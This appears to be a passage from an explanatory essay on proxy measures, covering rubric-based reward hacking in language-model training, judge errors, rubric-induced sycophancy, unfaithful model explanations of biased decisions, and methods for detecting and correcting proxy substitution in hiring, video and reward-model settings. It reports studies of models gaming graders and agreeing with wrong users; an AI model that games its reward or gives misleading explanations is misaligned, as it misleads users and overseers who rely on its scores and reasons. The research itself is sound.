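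Success and falsehood did not always increase together. Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented products more often while gaining almost no sales. The gains also appeared outside the simulation. When people compared product descriptions from the trained and original Llama models, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

### Grading against a written rubric

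Developers increasingly train models on open-ended work without asking people to compare the answers. They write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have another language model check each answer against it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call this a standard way to train models on tasks with no checkable answer. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

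reward = Σ *wₖsₖ* / Σ *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *sₖ* is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely causes, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for clear language. An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores 0.7.

A rubric makes the developers' idea of quality explicit, so anyone can inspect it, but the rubric and the judge's reading of it are both still proxies. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a model trained on AI feedback optimises another model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots.

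Yang and colleagues tested whether higher rubric scores mean better answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

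If one judge were just stricter than the other by a constant amount, both would still give rising scores to improving answers. Instead, the training judge's scores rose while the other judge's fell, which suggests that the model was learning to get higher scores from the training judge without writing better answers. Training improved the answers at first, but later made them worse.

Scores can rise in this way because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

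To measure judging errors, they took the criteria that a model had newly met according to its training judge, and counted those that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Common errors included accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement and giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

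A judge may even accept an answer's own claim that it is correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers that exploited such claims had a mean rubric score of 0.83. The mean fell to 0.42 when a model regraded them and had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

A more accurate judge does not help if the rubric omits something important. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric, written by a language model, that checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer with a factual error elsewhere still earns full marks.

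Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. After medical training with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training had changed the ratings as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
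|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The content of the rubrics offers a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on being correct or on leaving something out. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Under such rubrics, a model can gain points by adding relevant-sounding material. As training went on, the answers got longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics to see whether quality recovered.

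All these comparisons use the judgments of stronger language models as a stand-in for true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts on individual criteria, and it agreed with them about as well as experts usually agree with one another. That check did not cover the panel's overall preferences, and the panel may share some blind spots with the training judges.

An experiment with planted biases avoids part of this difficulty. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise. They therefore knew exactly which part of the reward was undeserved and could track the rest separately. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the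 score without the bonus stalled or fell.

The damage depended on what the bonus rewarded. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the original model scored 42.8. Training raised this to 47.4 with the unmodified judge and to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

The model exploited a bonus sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following task, favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting that bonus around step 116. It didn't begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers, until around step 478. In the two settings where the model never exploited the bonus, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for it to discover. Both patterns fit the earlier account of how selection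 spreads a trait.

A rubric can also encourage sycophancy without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

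After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second. The difference was small, but it grew throughout training, and the rate was higher with the first kind for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the rate was higher with the first kind for some and lower for others. The risk of sycophancy is greater when a rubric defines a desirable quality as agreeing with the user, but asking for a desirable quality does not generally make a model sycophantic.

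## Finding out whether a substitution has happened

Yang and colleagues could tell that rubric training had begun to make answers worse, but only because a stronger judge graded the same answers. An employer with a screening tool usually has only the tool's own results to go by, and these can look better every year while the tool gets worse at finding people who fit.

### A pass rate that improves

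Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs and 500 of them would fit. The tool passes anyone whose cover letter includes a story about helping a colleague. At first, 80% of those who fit and 20% of the rest include the story, so 400 + 100 = 500 people pass, and 80% of them fit. Then careers websites start recommending the story, and chatbots start adding it. The next year, 1,000 people apply and 500 would again fit, but 80% of the rest now include the story too. The tool passes 800 people, and 400 of them fit. That is 50%, about what the employer would get by picking applicants at random.

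The tool's own figures don't show the problem. The pass rate has risen from 50% to 80%, and a recruitment team could easily report this as a stronger field of applicants.

Direct assessment would reveal it. Each year the employer could pick 50 of the people who passed at random, invite them to spend a day working with the team they would join, and ask the team who fits. If a share *p* of all passers fit and the employer assesses *n* of them, the standard error of its estimate is

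√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 50 people, the standard error is about 6 percentage points when *p* is 80% and 7 points when it is 50%. The standard error of the difference between the two years is about 9 points, so the expected gap of 30 points is more than three times as large. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size.

A slow decline is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, the employer would have to assess about 1,100 people each year, more than the number who pass.

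The assessors will also make mistakes. If they misjudge one in ten of the people who fit and one in ten of those who don't, they will find that about 74% of the first year's passers fit and 50% of the second year's. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24 but is still easy to see. It could disappear if the assessors have read the cover letters and give the story as much weight as the tool does, so they should not see the letters before judging.

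### Test data with the old correlation built in

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples set aside before training. Held-out letters from the first year contain the same link between the story and fit as the training letters. The tool is right about 800 of that year's 1,000 applicants, because it passes 400 who fit and rejects 400 who don't. The developers could rerun this test every year and still get 80%, although the tool is right about only 500 of the second year's applicants.

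In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, a sentence often implies another that shares many of its words. HANS is a test set with many pairs in which shared words are misleading, such as "the cook thanked the waiter" and "the waiter thanked the cook". BERT scored about 84% on held-out examples but only about 52% on HANS, where a coin toss would score 50%.

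HANS was built to test an existing suspicion that models relied on shared words. A more general test changes the signal while holding the goal fixed. The employer could remove the story from a sample of letters, leave everything else alone and score the letters again. The applicants' fit hasn't changed, so any change in their scores comes from the edit.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this kind of test. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers keep the patterns that are statistically associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the two sentences in each example. Running the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a model from another developer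 checks the meaning. The researchers then measure how much the edits change the classifier's predictions.

Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. Neither model relied on one of the strongest patterns. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high as without the pattern. A model could exploit such a correlation in its training data, but an analyst who finds one still has to check whether the model does.

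The method can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, which leaves out topic and most of style. When several patterns occurred in the same example, the edits removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

### Edits that change too much

An edit can also change things the tester meant to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the opening vowel affected one reward model's scores, which it presumably should not.

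One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, corrected the typing errors. The new version scored −5.6. The errors caused the difference, but comparing the two versions would suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the text again. GPT-4o restored the initial vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6. For a text that originally has the feature, the estimated effect is

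effect = reward after two rewrites − reward after one rewrite

This gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the correct result. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its accidental corrections tend to cancel out. For a text that originally lacks the feature, the order of subtraction is reversed.

The cancellation requires the rewriter to make the same kinds of accidental change in both directions. A rewriter that invents facts when it lengthens an answer, but not when it shortens one, would break this condition. The effect of the accidental changes on the reward model's score must also not depend on the feature under test. If typing errors lower the score more in a review that begins with a vowel, some of their effect will not cancel.

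For several leading reward models, simply comparing the average rewards of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported preference for length may come from how people have measured it. This doesn't affect Fein and colleagues' results, because they compared correct answers with wordier versions of the same answers instead of averaging over unrelated ones. It does affect judgements about repairs. One reward model, meant to correct another's preference for length, had improved less than a simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity instead.

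The rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

A tester may care more about whether an effect changes a decision than about its size. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that neutralises the formatting, length or tone of the winning answer in a pair while keeping the losing answer fixed. If the reward model then prefers the other answer, the surface features had decided the result. When no valid edit is available, the method gives the pair a sensitivity of zero. An audit of a reward model based on these scores should exclude those pairs, because otherwise untestable pairs will count as evidence that the model is sound.

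### Signals that carry the same information

An employer worried that its hiring tool relies on rowing might delete every mention of it, retrain the tool, and find that it recommends almost the same people. Other entries on the CV may carry the same information, so this result does not show that rowing never mattered.

Suppose that five entries each indicate correctly whether an applicant comes from a wealthy family 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A tool that follows the majority will be right 99.1% of the time. If the employer deletes any one entry and the tool breaks ties at random, it will still be right 97.2% of the time. If the employer deletes all five, the tool can only guess, and it will be right 50% of the time if half the applicants come from wealthy families. Deleting the entries one at a time, and putting each back before deleting the next, would make all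 five look unimportant.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes the legal version of this problem, in which a model uses proxies, or stand-ins, for a trait that the law forbids firms to consider, such as race or a genetic condition. A model without access to the trait will find proxies for it if the trait helps to predict what the firm wants to know and nothing else in the data captures the same information more directly. Removing the obvious proxies makes the model rely on less intuitive ones. For example, a model without data on race or hairstyles might use the television programmes people stream or the hair products they buy. A proxy can also consist of many pieces of data that mean little separately, so someone reading through the list of inputs may not notice it.

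Standard measures of feature importance have the same weakness. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) explains that when features are correlated, many of these measures spread the importance of the one that matters across the others. In one simulation, features with no effect of their own ranked above those that produced the result.

The employer should therefore test related signals as a group. For example, it could remove rowing, sailing, skiing and expensive schools together and see how much the recommendations change. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) takes this approach in medicine, measuring how much patients' social circumstances as a whole matter to the results of hip replacements. A group's total can also mislead. If two closely correlated features push the prediction in opposite directions, their contributions cancel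 out and the group appears to matter little.

The result also depends on how the employer removes the group. A common shortcut is to shuffle a feature, giving each applicant someone else's value, which avoids retraining the model. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) found that shuffling and removing gave nearly the same accuracy for a single feature. With three or more, shuffling reduced accuracy noticeably more than removing did. Without retraining, the model still uses the shuffled values, so it makes errors that a model without those features would not make. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) also suggests retraining without the group when groups are correlated with one another.

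Retraining shows whether a new tool could work without the signals. To learn what the current tool relies on, the employer has to change all the related entries on a CV together and rescore it with the same tool.

Prince and Schwarcz also suggest a way to find out what a signal stands in for. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims. If it added their race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. Membership therefore stands in for genetic risk and not for race, even though African Americans may pay more as a result.

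An employer could do the same with rowing and family income. But it would need to know applicants' family incomes, and many employers avoid collecting this information so that nobody can accuse them of using it. Prince and Schwarcz propose that the law allow, and perhaps require, firms to collect data on protected traits so that they and others can run these tests.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

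Employers learn how well applicants would do a job only if they hire them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this a selective labels problem and gives lending as another example, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

In the cover letter example, assessing only the people who pass would show that the share who fit has fallen from 80% to 50%, but not why. The story may no longer be a sign of fit, or it may be as good a sign as before while fewer suitable people apply. Suppose that only 200 of the second year's 1,000 applicants would fit, and that the story still appears in 80% of their letters and 20% of the others. Then 160 people who fit and 160 who don't will pass, so the share who fit will also be 50%.

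| | First year | Everyone learns the story | Fewer suitable applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 500 | 800 | 320 |
| Share of passers who fit | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of rejected applicants who fit | 20% | 50% | 6% |

The employer can distinguish the two explanations by checking how many of the rejected applicants are suitable. If everyone has learned the story, rejected applicants are suitable as often as those who pass, and the employer needs a new tool. If suitable people have stopped applying, very few of the rejected applicants are suitable, and the employer needs to advertise elsewhere. The number of applicants who pass would also differ between the two explanations in this example, but not if the employer always interviewed the same number of people.

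The employer can find out by inviting some rejected applicants, chosen at random, to the same trial day. If it invites 25, it should expect about 12 good fits in the case shown in the second column and one or two in the third. In the third case, most of those invited will have wasted a day. A video service loses less from this kind of test because it can insert a random video into a feed now and then, while a bank risks much more because it has to lend real money.

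Past records can't easily replace random admission. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares ways of screening CVs using a firm's archives. If an algorithm chooses someone the firm never interviewed, the archives contain no result for that person. The paper's ideal test is an experiment that assigns the screening method at random.

The gap in the records is a bigger problem if the people who made the earlier decisions knew things they didn't write down, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose recruiters hired a few applicants without the story because they had met them at a careers fair and liked them. These people may do very well in the job, but the employer can't conclude that other applicants without the story would have done so too. Precise estimates from such records require assuming that the recorded information accounts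 for who was hired, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. Hiring at random makes both assumptions true by design.

### Averages that hide reversals

A signal can track the goal for most people and mislead about others. Suppose that a video service tests a change to its recommendations and waits long enough to see how many viewers keep their subscriptions:

| | Share of viewers | Change in daily watch time | Change in retention |
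|---|---|---|---|
| New viewers | 80% | +6 minutes | +2 points |
| Heavy viewers | 20% | +3 minutes | −5 points |
| All viewers | 100% | +5.4 minutes | +0.6 points |

Comparing the proxy with the goal separately in each group can reveal a mismatch that the overall figures hide. For example, watch time may look like a good proxy for retention because both rise overall, even though more watching is associated with more cancellations among heavy viewers.

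Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for proxies that includes a check of this kind. It combines three quantities from past experiments:

*R* = 0.6*C* + 0.2*DA* + 0.2(1 − *FR*)

*C* is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *DA*, directional accuracy, is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. *FR*, the fragility rate, is the share of groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

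Amudala applied the score to an advertising dataset with about 14 million observations and a short-video dataset with about 7,000 users. In advertising, the best proxy predicted the right overall direction in 100% of the experiments and had a fragility rate of 13%. In video, it predicted the right overall direction in 97% of the experiments but had a fragility rate of 68%, so early signals often moved one way for some viewers and the other way for viewers as a whole. Amudala suggests that very active viewers may already be watching as much as they want.

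The fragility rate compares a group's watch time with everyone's retention, so it does not quite measure the danger in the table above. It would not flag the heavy viewers, whose own retention fell, because their watch time and overall retention both rose. If their watch time had fallen too, the fragility rate would have flagged them even though the proxy was right about them. Amudala chose this comparison because a product team often has to ask whether a group's early results support the same decision as the overall outcome. A team that wants to know whether a group is worse off should compare the proxy with that group's own long-term results.

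Random variation also produces reversals. If the true effect in each of five equal groups is positive and as large as its standard error, there is a 58% chance that at least one group will show a negative effect by luck. Amudala does not correct for this, so some of the 68% may be noise.

The evidence that early signals lead to good decisions is also weaker than it looks. Amudala reports that decisions based on the best proxies agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average. But the experiments were simulated by dividing up existing data, and the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments. Launching every change without measuring anything would have agreed with the long-term outcome exactly as often. The combined score also picked the same best proxy as correlation alone.

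Real experiments with varied changes are a better test. Amudala cites a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, who used 200 experiments at Netflix to check predictions from the first 14 days against results after 63 days. The two were consistent 95% of the time, and the predictions had a precision of 79% for decisions to launch. At that precision, about one in five launches based on the predictions would have been a mistake.

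### Reasons that sound right

A manager who doubts the tool may ask it why it rejected someone. A language model will give a fluent answer, such as that the applicant showed little evidence of teamwork, but that answer may be unrelated to what produced the score.

Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons did not reliably reduce bias in hiring. They cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can justify a biased decision without revealing its cause. They also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that AI agents revealed biases in their decisions but not in their statements. More advanced models sometimes had less bias in their statements and more in their decisions, so an employer that judged models by their explanations could choose the more biased one.

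However, the employer can test what an explanation predicts. If lack of teamwork was the reason, adding a convincing account of teamwork to the CV should raise the score, and removing an unrelated hobby should not change it. If the first edit changes nothing and the second changes the decision, the explanation was false.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) turns this test into a training method. An explainer model suggests why a reward model prefers one answer to another, and edits to the answers show whether the preference changes as the explanation implies. Training on the results enables the explainer to suggest explanations for pairs it has not seen. Jiang and colleagues (2024) had earlier edited answers to vary qualities chosen in advance, which limits the search to reasons people have already thought of.

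Passing such a test shows that the stated reason affects the score, but does not rule out other reasons. For example, a tool's score might depend on teamwork exactly as stated, but depend three times as strongly on rowing.

### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

All these tests require somebody to suspect that the score no longer reflects progress toward the goal. Managers who habitually mistake a measure for the goal, which is called surrogation, are unlikely to suspect this.

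Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, expected pay to make surrogation worse. They reasoned that people tend to replace a hard question with an easier one, and that a bonus tied to one number makes the easier question more prominent. In two experiments, managers were most prone to surrogation when paid on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less so when paid on several measures of the same aim.

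Surrogation differs from cheating. A recruiter who knows that the story about helping a colleague has become worthless, but keeps passing applicants to earn a bonus, still understands the goal. A recruiter affected by surrogation sees the pass rate rise to 80% and believes that the applicants have improved. Removing the bonus may change the first recruiter's behaviour but not the second's. *Surrogation*, the abstract of a talk, describes later research which found that the mere presence of a measure can lead managers to surrogate, even when it doesn't affect their pay. The research also supported the idea that surrogation takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

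People may mistake measures for strategic aims partly because measures are easier to picture. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* recorded people's brain activity while they considered phrases describing each. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active for measures than for strategic aims. This fits that explanation, but does not by itself show that concreteness causes the mistake.

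The employer can check for surrogation by asking its recruiters about cases where the measure and the goal conflict. It might describe two versions of the tool, one with a higher pass rate and the other with better results on the trial day, and ask which they would keep. Recruiters who choose the first, or who see no conflict, have probably begun to treat the pass rate as the goal. It also helps if the people who run the trial day are not responsible for the pass rate, because they then have less reason to explain away a bad result.

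### Reliance on a signal and damage to the goal

Suppose the employer can't arrange a trial day and has only the letters and the tool. The employer removes the story from a sample of first-year letters, and every applicant who had passed now fails. The same test on the second year's letters gives the same result. The tool has not changed, so it relies on the story equally in both years. Yet 80% of the applicants it passed in the first year would fit, compared with only 50% in the second. Further edits to the letters would not reveal this drop, because it comes from a change in the applicants.

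Reber and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method measures how strongly a reward model responds to length or tone, but it is not clear how that response will affect the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward. A strong response may do little harm if the feature does accompany good answers, while heavy optimisation pressure may make even a weak response very harmful.

An employer can draw some conclusions without measuring fit. If editing a signal never changes the score, applicants gain nothing by faking it, and the employer can check other signals. If the tool responds to something nobody would defend using, such as a typeface, the employer can object on that basis alone. But to show that fit has declined, somebody has to assess it.

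That assessment must also be independent of the score, meaning that whatever inflates one should not inflate the other. OpenAI's user test of its GPT-4o update wasn't independent, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the company had added to training. A second language model that reads the same cover letters may also rate the story highly. A day's work with the team is better evidence, because an applicant can't do it well by adding a paragraph to a letter. To assess a chatbot's advice independently, a developer might ask users a month later whether following it had helped. Many will not reply, and some will misremember, but the chatbot can't improve their answers just by sounding more agreeable when it gives the advice.

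## Correcting or limiting the substitution

If trial days show that an employer's tool no longer finds people who fit, the employer will probably try to repair the tool before abandoning it. The employer can look for a better signal, add more signals or correct the score. If none of that works, it can rely less on high scores or return the decision to people.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

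A video service wants viewers to keep their subscriptions, but it may test a new ranking for only a week or two, so it needs an early metric that predicts retention. Companies that run many experiments have records of how early metrics and long-term outcomes moved together. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) worked out how to use such records at Google.

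They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between the effect on the proxy that an experiment measures and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = ρ / √(1 + *V*/*T*)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, across many experiments. *V* is the variance of the experiment's measurement error, and *T* is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. A good proxy must move with the outcome, and the experiment must be able to detect that movement.

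Measurement error shrinks as an experiment includes more people, so the best proxy depends on the experiment's size. In a hypothetical example, ρ is 0.8 for viewers' star ratings and 0.5 for watch time. Few viewers give ratings, so in a small experiment *V*/*T* is 15 for ratings and 1 for watch time.

| Size of experiment | Quality of ratings | Quality of watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.35 |
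| 10 times as large | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 100 times as large | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The small experiment should use watch time, although it is the poorer guide to retention, because the ratings would be mostly noise.

A service can also combine several metrics in a weighted sum. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing the investment portfolio with the highest return for its risk. A metric's covariance with the long-term outcome corresponds to its return, and the variability of the sum, including measurement error, corresponds to the portfolio's risk. Two nearly identical metrics should not both get a large weight, for the same reason that an investor gains little from holding two shares that always rise and fall together.

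The records can be misleading because the same users produce both measurements. If a test group happens to contain keen viewers, watch time and retention will both look better. In one artificial example in the paper, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the errors are large and correlate at 0.7, so the measured effects correlate at about 0.53. The researchers therefore fit a statistical model that separates true effects from errors before they choose the weights.

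They tested the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system. On held-out experiments, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric. One metric that specialists had considered relevant to long-term satisfaction had a quality of only 0.030. Under the paper's assumptions, a quality of 0.302 means that the measured proxy and the true outcome move in the same direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The proxy and outcome should agree more often when results are statistically significant, and teams usually act only on those results.

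*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) treats sensitivity and agreement as separate aims. Sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which a metric changed by a statistically significant amount, and agreement is the metric's correlation with the long-term outcome. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the outcome. The early value of the outcome correlated best but was the least sensitive. The paper's algorithm searches for combinations of metrics that cannot improve on one aim without getting worse on the other, and the researchers then choose among them. Some of these proxies were eight times as sensitive as the outcome metric and consistently moved in the same direction. But "long-term" means the last seven days of an experiment, which may be a poor guide to the following year.

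Amudala's PROXIMA score, from 2026, adds a check for groups of users in which the early metric moves the other way.

All these methods assume that the next experiment will resemble earlier ones, which Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a service has only adjusted its ranking, its records of past experiments can't show what will happen when it introduces autoplay. The records also date from before teams were trying to raise the new proxy. Once launches depend on the proxy, teams have a reason to find ways to raise it without improving retention, so the service should keep comparing the two.

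### Several metrics at once

The American bank Wells Fargo measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Under intense pressure to sell more, its staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, cites the case as a warning against relying on one number.

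Thomas, who later expanded the argument into a paper with David Uminsky, recommends looking at several metrics without merging them into a single score. Thomas also recommends combining the numbers with first-hand accounts, and involving both experts and the people the metrics affect most. Most teachers, for instance, could have foreseen what would happen when schools judged them mainly by test scores.

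Separate metrics help people decide whether to launch or keep a system. But training usually needs one score, and once developers add the metrics together, the optimiser can again raise whichever is easiest to raise. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes several ways to make a score harder to exploit.

*Diversification* spreads the weight over more signals. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, an applicant gains β²/*c* points by faking a signal that has weight β and costs *c* to fake. If the employer divides the same weight equally among four signals that each cost *c* to fake, the applicant gains a quarter as many points in total. This works only if each signal takes separate effort to fake, so the benefit disappears if a chatbot can add four convincing stories to a letter as easily as one. Manheim similarly notes that testing more subjects in schools does not help if pupils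 cheat on all the tests.

An employer can also keep its signals secret, as examiners do with exam questions. Applicants who know the goal but not the signals have more reason to pursue the goal. People can work out the signals by comparing results, so *secrecy* works best for a measure the employer uses once and then replaces. It can also reduce trust, and the law sometimes requires transparency. Developers of an AI system can similarly keep a measure out of training, but it becomes less reliable if they repeatedly use it to choose which version of the system to keep.

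*Randomisation* leaves applicants unsure how much each signal will count. But in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, applicants respond to a signal's average weight, so a signal that counts half the time attracts as much faking as one that always counts half as much. The fixed weight is also fairer, because identical applicants get identical scores. Randomisation is more useful when people dislike risk, or when the employer assigns different weights to different groups to find out which weights work best.

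Choosing the measure afterwards lets evaluators ignore signals that people have obviously gamed, but it also lets them favour people they like or justify a decision they have already made. Manheim suggests announcing a list of measures in advance and allowing only limited changes later, such as dropping some or adjusting their weights, preferably made by an uninvolved third party. People still get feedback late, which makes it less useful.

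None of these methods captures a quality that nobody can measure. Neth points out that even a set of proxies can leave out features that matter. In the earlier example of a feed with four attributes, adding diversity to a proxy made up of revenue and quality raises the final true value from 14.1 to 17.3, out of a possible 20, but community well-being still falls to zero. Manheim argues that even a rudimentary measure of a neglected quality can reduce the pressure against it, so a rough survey of well-being may help more than another precise measure of revenue.

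### Correcting the reward

If developers know that a reward model overvalues a trait, they can subtract points for it, but they have to decide how many. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse.

They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and require that the trained model endorse the belief no more often than the starting model did. Among all models that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model that ordinary training would produce. Developers would get the same model by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every endorsement:

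λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

Here β is the optimisation pressure and *r* is the reward. For a given prompt, *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) among the starting model's endorsements, and *m*₀ is the same average among its corrections. If *m*₀ is larger, training already makes endorsements rarer, so the penalty is zero.

Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief in 30% of its answers. Half of the endorsements receive a reward of 1 and half receive 0, while every correction receives 0.5. The average rewards are equal, but training at β = 4 would raise the share of endorsements to 62%, because it strongly favours the highest-scoring answers. Subtracting a penalty of 0.33 from each endorsement's reward keeps the share at 30%. At β = 1, a penalty of 0.12 is enough, so developers have to recalculate the penalty when they change β. Because the penalty is the same for every endorsement,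 it doesn't change how likely one endorsement is relative to another, or one correction relative to another.

The correction does not remove the 30% of endorsements that the model started with. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Another language model could do this, but users often only imply what they believe, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. The detector is therefore another proxy, and training may exploit its errors.

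Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts. This penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

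Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model from the inside. Just before it calculates a reward, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, the vector *h*. The researchers averaged these vectors for wordy correct answers and subtracted the average for concise correct answers. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p* that represents wordiness. They then removed the part of each answer's vector that lies along that direction:

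*h*_new = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

The product *p* · *h* measures how far the vector extends in the direction *p*, and α sets how much of this to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. This does not require retraining the reward model.

The correction reduced length bias both in the older model that favoured long answers and in newer ones that penalised them. In one test, five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers for every school mathematics problem. The correction almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction also reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five models and the effect of answer position in three.

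With all three corrections, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that performance did not get significantly worse, but they allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on that test's leaderboard.

Removing too much can also destroy useful information. The researchers tested whether reward models preferred high stated confidence for right answers and low stated confidence for wrong ones. For the Skywork-Qwen-8B model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even α = 1 reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13.

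The method failed for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues made the reward models agree less with users who were wrong, the models also agreed less with users who were right, or got worse in some other way. Agreement with the user shares a direction with useful information in these models, so removing the agreement also removes the information. The researchers put the preference for familiar writing styles in the same category, because style is tied to content and the preference can have several sources.

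Developers also have to know about a bias before they can remove it. Once they remove it, the easiest remaining signal becomes the most attractive one to exploit.

### Applying less pressure

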